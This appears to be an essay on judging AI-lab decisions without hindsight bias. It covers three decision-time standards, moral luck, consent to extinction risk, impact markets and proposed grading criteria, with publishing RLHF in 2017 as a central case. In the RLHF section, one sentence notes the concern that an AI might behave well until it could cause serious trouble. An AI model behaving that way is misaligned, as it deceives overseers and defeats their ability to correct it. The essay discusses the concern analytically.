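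People on the losing side may be more prone to hindsight bias. PsyPost's *Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats for Biden’s win* reports a study that found this pattern in the 2020 US presidential election. Perhaps a defeat hurts less if it seems to have been predictable. If the same happened with AI, the people most upset by the outcome would be the most likely to say they had expected it, but one election is weak evidence for this.

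People without a stake may not do much better. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which people who didn't care about the results failed to correct for these biases even after researchers had warned them. It adds that intelligence analysts, the officials who use their reports and the overseers who evaluate them all judge past estimates in hindsight. Safety researchers, donors and historians will be in much the same position. If the seven-point shift in memory applies, a donor who was 60% confident in 2018 that a project would help might sincerely remember having been 67% confident if things went well, or 53% if they went badly.

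## Judging the decisions by what could be known at the time

Anyone who doesn't want the outcome to sway their judgement can give a decision-time verdict, which is a judgement of the decision instead of its result. This verdict could rest on any of three standards. By the belief standard, a decision is good if it made sense given what the people deciding believed. By the evidence standard, it is good if it made sense given what their evidence supported. By the inquiry standard, it is good if it would still have made sense after they had asked a reasonable number of questions.

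Suppose founding a lab is worthwhile as long as the chance that it causes a disaster is below 15%. The founder believes the chance is 2%. The evidence he has supports an estimate of 10%, but a month of talking to critics would have turned up facts that raised it to 30%. His decision is justified if we judge it by what he believed or by the evidence he had, but not if we judge it by what he could have found out.

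He could have known that the critics were worth asking, even without knowing what they would tell him. Suppose there was a one in five chance that they would raise the estimate to 30% and a four in five chance that they would lower it to 5%, which averages 10%. Suppose also that the lab's benefits are worth 15 units and each percentage point of risk subtracts one. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 15 − 10 = 5. If he asks first and founds the lab only if they lower the estimate, the expected value is 0.8 × (15 − 5) = 8. So he should ask unless a month's delay would lose more than 3 units.

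The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, is a real case. Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, and three of them looked into it more closely. In a report dated the year after the test, the three agreed but still called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire, but nobody in charge knew it then, so it can't count in their favor. The decision to go ahead probably passes by the belief and evidence standards. It looks worse by the inquiry standard, because the physicists themselves wanted more work and everybody's life was at stake.

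### Publishing RLHF in 2017

When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered training a system on simulated human judgements. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real judgements would be more convincing. The experiment went surprisingly well, and the team published the results. Christiano's reasons for the work, given in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, depended on publication because he wanted other researchers to see that the method was practical and start working on its deeper problems.

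The decision meets the belief standard if Christiano remembers his beliefs correctly. He described them in January 2023, when ChatGPT had just made RLHF famous and people were blaming him for it. But he had first posted about the idea in 2015, so he didn't make it up afterwards.

To apply the evidence standard, we need the objections that people already knew in 2017. One was that RLHF would fail on very capable systems, because people can't judge the consequences of everything an AI does, and an AI might behave well until it could cause serious trouble. Christiano says he already held this view in 2015, and it was why he wanted others to work on fixes. Many researchers also thought the method was impractical, and the experiment was a good way to test that. Some people were already worried that efforts to make AI safer could backfire.

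The more specific objection, that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, is harder to date. The critic who pressed it in 2023 mentioned arguing about it for the previous two years, so only since about 2021. In 2017 there was little sign that RLHF would have a large commercial effect. Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, tried a version with language models that summer, and it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

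Christiano was too optimistic about the benefits. He planned to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Amplification is a more ambitious method in which people use AI helpers to judge harder tasks. He says both schedules were about 2.5 times too short. Research projects often run late, so the evidence in 2017 probably supported a smaller benefit than he expected. But it supported only a small acceleration, so the decision still seems reasonable given what could be known at the time.

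Christiano's decision is harder to defend by the inquiry standard. He meant to use RLHF on language models from the start, so he could have asked who else would want a language model that did what people told it to. A few conversations with people who sold software might have been enough to raise the commercial objection four years early, though they might also have reassured him. The critic recalls Christiano arguing later that if a lack of RLHF were really holding back sales, people with more interest in sales would already be working on it, and most people he asked in 2017 would probably have agreed. It seems fair to conclude that the decision meets this standard too, but with less confidence.

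We can judge now whether these decisions were reasonable given what people knew at the time. Nothing that happens during the rest of the transition should change those judgments, although new evidence of what people knew, such as an email from 2017, might. But we can't infer from them whether the decisions helped or harmed. If losing a year of preparation turns out to have done serious damage, publishing RLHF may have been harmful even though it was reasonable.

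They also do not cover what came next. Christiano's team later refined RLHF until it seemed ready for use in products, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two years after he left. Each of these decisions should be judged separately, and the evidence that RLHF was commercially valuable was stronger each time. Christiano thinks the best argument that he and his colleagues did harm is that people worried about safety helped to train large language models at all.

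### Blame for bad luck

Some philosophers doubt that it is enough to judge a decision by what could be known at the time. Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If a child runs into the road and the truck can't stop in time, the driver will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he has hardly anything to blame himself for. His negligence is the same in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs into the road.

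This conflicts with the Control Principle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), that we can morally judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. Most people find the principle obvious when they hear it, yet they blame a murderer more than someone who tried to kill but missed because the intended victim tripped.

Nagel thinks the same is true of large political gambles. The Decembrists, Russian officers who rebelled against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had won. Because they lost, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the soldiers they had persuaded to join them. We can also assess their decision by what they could have known, but Nagel thinks the outcome still matters.

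People judge a decision partly by its outcome, and hindsight bias can't explain this away, because they can state the verdict for each outcome before they know which one occurred. A parent on the way back to a baby they left in a running bath already knows that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it hasn't. Similarly, the founder of an AI lab could have said in 2015, "If this goes wrong, I will have helped to cause it."

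One reply, attributed to the philosopher Michael Zimmerman by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that luck affects how much people are responsible for but not how blameworthy they are. The murderer is responsible for a death and the failed murderer isn't, but they are equally wicked. This seems the best way to treat the labs. If two founders took equal care but only one's AI caused a catastrophe, that founder would have far more to answer for, and might owe the victims far more, but would have been no more reckless, which is what the decision grade measures.

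The inquiry standard still depends partly on luck. If a founder never consulted his critics but they would have reassured him, his decision passes, even though he was just as careless as a founder who didn't ask and whose critics would have warned him. A reviewer who cares about blame should therefore consider whether asking seemed worthwhile at the time, as well as what the answer would have been.

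### Founders and Gauguin

The philosopher Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "moral luck", imagined a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin who abandons his family to pursue his art in Tahiti. He can't know beforehand whether he will be any good. Lang (2018) explains in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that Williams thought only success could give this Gauguin grounds for thinking he had been justified. If he drowns on the way, he merely lacks a justification, because his talent was never tested, but if he arrives and paints badly, he was wrong to go.

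Founding an AI lab to be the safer builder looks like a similar gamble. A lab that goes bankrupt before anyone can test its safeguards is like the painter who drowns, and a lab whose safeguards fail is like the painter without talent. The case is less clear if a rival causes the catastrophe. That looks like the shipwreck, but if the rival hurried because of the new lab, the lab's founders failed at what they set out to do.

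The founders would find it harder than Gauguin to know that they had succeeded. People can judge his success by looking at his paintings, but a lab succeeds, in the sense its founders need, only if the world does better than in the baseline, which nobody can observe. So even a good outcome might not give them the justification that Williams thought success would give Gauguin.

They also say more in advance to defend their decisions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes building a possibly very dangerous technology as "a calculated bet", on the assumption that powerful AI may be coming regardless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a fuller version of this argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), when he was about to join the company. He judges Anthropic "net positive in expectation". He thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to do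 certain useful things, such as sharing credible evidence of danger, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He believes this outweighs what the company adds to the race, but he is "less sure than I'd like to be". If bets like this are good by the evidence standard, the founders can justify them without waiting for success.

The stronger objection is about who bears the risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should try to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, unlike the driver, has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives his company may be risking. Some people inside the companies have come to agree. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing the leading labs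 of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

Williams accepted that Gauguin's family would still have grounds to complain even if he painted masterpieces. The passengers would also have grounds to complain, even if the taxi landed safely on the other side. Nagel himself allows that some acts are so risky "that no results can make them all right".

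Häggström concedes that no project affecting many people could go ahead if each person had a veto, and that anything less than a veto isn't informed consent in the medical sense. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

A founder who believes that others will build powerful AI anyway can argue that the danger already exists and that he is reducing it by building AI more safely than they would. If he is right, people are safer with him involved. But they have only his word for it, and he could have tried to stop the development instead. Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, proposes a stricter rule in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He thinks nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit", or make that decision without involving people who have no conflict of interest. By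 that rule, a positive expected value isn't enough, and Carlsmith's doubts would have been a reason not to found Anthropic unless its founders could show that they were reducing a risk rather than imposing one.

Judging decisions one at a time can also hide their combined risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development wipes out humanity. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each had a 2% chance of wiping out humanity, every one would meet the limit, but humanity's chance of surviving them all would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

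### Making later judgement fairer

The simplest protection against hindsight is a dated record of what people expected and why. Carlsmith's post is a good example. He gives his reasons, his doubts and the pay and shares that might distort his views, and he says that finding he can no longer write publicly as much as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. Most of the early decisions have no record as clear. Christiano's guess that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days appears in a footnote he added long after writing the 2023 post. Anthropic explained its founding in *Core Views on AI Safety*, which was public by March 2023, about two years after the company began. Both accounts may be honest, but their authors already knew some of what had happened.

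Writing things down in advance doesn't seem to remove the writer's bias. According to Rubin, Blank and colleagues had expected preregistration to help the researchers in their poster survey, and were surprised that it made no difference. But a preregistered plan is not quite a forecast, because a researcher can record how she will test an idea without recording how likely she thinks it is to be true.

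Fixing the criteria in advance hasn't clearly made results more trustworthy either. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. The two groups had similar numbers of positive results and statistical errors, and similar effect sizes, although the preregistered studies more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed. The studies weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the comparison could have missed a benefit.

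I think these results are a much stronger argument against relying on people to remember their own records fairly than against keeping records. If a donor wrote "60%" in 2018 and later remembers having been 67% sure, the note won't change how the memory feels, but anyone else can read the original figure.

Another remedy is to keep reviewers ignorant of the outcome. Fischhoff found that telling people to ignore an outcome hardly helps, so it is better if they never learn it. For a small decision, such as a grant, a reviewer could get a file that stops on the day of the decision. If the person who compiles the file knows the outcome, they may pick out the warnings that came true, so it would be safer to seal the file at the time. For the transition as a whole, reviewers can be ignorant of the outcome only if they work before it happens, which is a good reason to grade the early decisions now.

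Reviewers who know how a decision turned out can try to imagine the opposite outcome. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff in which people read about the design of some experiments. Those who also saw the results found them less surprising than people who considered the same results only as possibilities, and thought them more likely to hold up if someone repeated the experiment. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people to explain how an experiment could have come out the other way, the bias shrank but didn't disappear.

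The number of explanations reviewers have to produce affects their judgment. In a later study using the war between the British and the Gurkhas, people who had to list two thoughts about a different ending judged that ending more likely. People who had to list ten judged it less likely, apparently because they ran out of ideas and took this as a sign that it couldn't have happened. A panel judging OpenAI after a catastrophe should therefore ask each member for two ways things might have gone well, not a long list.

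Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias to correct in their own experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 students. They suggest that this was because everyone had to explain an alternative result before giving their ratings. But no group skipped this step, so the experiments can't show whether it reduced the bias or the bias was weak to begin with.

### Paying for success afterwards

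Later judgements can influence earlier decisions if people expect funding to depend on those judgements. In the simplest form of retroactive funding, according to *Impact Markets*, a funder announces that it will give money for good things, and someone who does one may be paid afterwards. In more complex versions, investors pay for a project at the start in return for certificates, which they hope to sell to the funder if the project succeeds.

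*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* explains why these markets may fund projects that are expected to do harm. Certificates for a project that did terrible harm are worth nothing, the same as certificates for a project that had no effect, so investors gain from good results and don't pay for bad ones. If a project has a 10% chance of turning out well, and its certificates would then sell for $1 million, they are worth $100,000 today, even if everybody agrees that the project will probably do great harm. Betting against the certificates doesn't help, because anyone who does so below that price loses money on average.

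Shares in an AI company have some of the same features. Axios reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's coming stock market listing could value it at $2 trillion. If its AI caused a catastrophe, the shares could fall only to zero, however much everyone else lost. But the shareholders would have to live in the damaged world too, which gives them a reason for caution that an investor in a distant charity might lack.

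The proposed fix is to pay for a project's expected value at the start or the value of what it achieved, whichever is lower. A reckless project that got lucky would then earn nothing. But funders would have to estimate the earlier expected value after seeing the success, and hindsight bias could inflate their estimates. Suppose a project had a 60% chance of saving one life and a 40% chance of causing two deaths. Its expected value was 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 lives, so nobody should have started it. If the project succeeds and knowing this doubles a funder's estimate of its original odds, as in Fischhoff's experiments, 60% becomes 75%. The expected value then becomes 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = +0.25 lives, and a funder who sincerely follows the rule still rewards a bad bet.

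One careless funder is also enough to spoil the scheme, because a certificate's price depends on the most anyone will pay for it.

Some readers of the post suggested that people should put up money they would lose if their project did harm, or buy insurance against the damage. Either could work for ordinary harm, but would not deter someone from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money.

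Denis Drescher and two colleagues, who were building such a market, replied that prizes and ordinary financial markets already create similar incentives, and that anyone with money can reward whatever they like. They also expected large benefits. If only one project in ten succeeds, a funder who pays afterwards has a tenth as many projects to deal with, and investors with better local knowledge can find good projects. These are advantages for projects that can't do much harm, but the critics seem right about AI labs.

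Historians and prize committees could create the same incentive without paying anybody. If they honour whichever founders were in charge when things went well, the next generation will learn that gambling is rewarded.

### Criteria for grading a decision

People could agree today on what they will look for when they grade a decision about powerful AI, such as founding a lab, releasing a model or funding a research programme. A sample might be:

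- Before acting, the people responsible wrote down by how many weeks they expected to bring powerful AI forward, how much risk they expected to remove, and how much risk they thought a lost year adds. Ranges count, but "probably small" doesn't.
- They put the best objection they had heard in writing, after asking at least one well-informed person who had no money at stake.
- They named the cheapest investigation that could have changed their minds, and either carried it out or explained why it wasn't worth the delay.
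- They added up the risk of the whole series of steps they were planning, not just the next one.
- They said in advance what would make them stop, and they stopped if it happened.
- Somebody outside the organisation, and answerable to the public, had the power to block the decision.

Reviewers would also have to decide in advance how many of these criteria a decision must meet. Otherwise they could require fewer of founders who succeeded and more of those who failed. Based on the public record, the 2017 RLHF paper would miss at least the first criterion. That standard would be harsh for the paper, since nobody was asking for such estimates then, but a lab that releases a model in 2027 won't have the same excuse.
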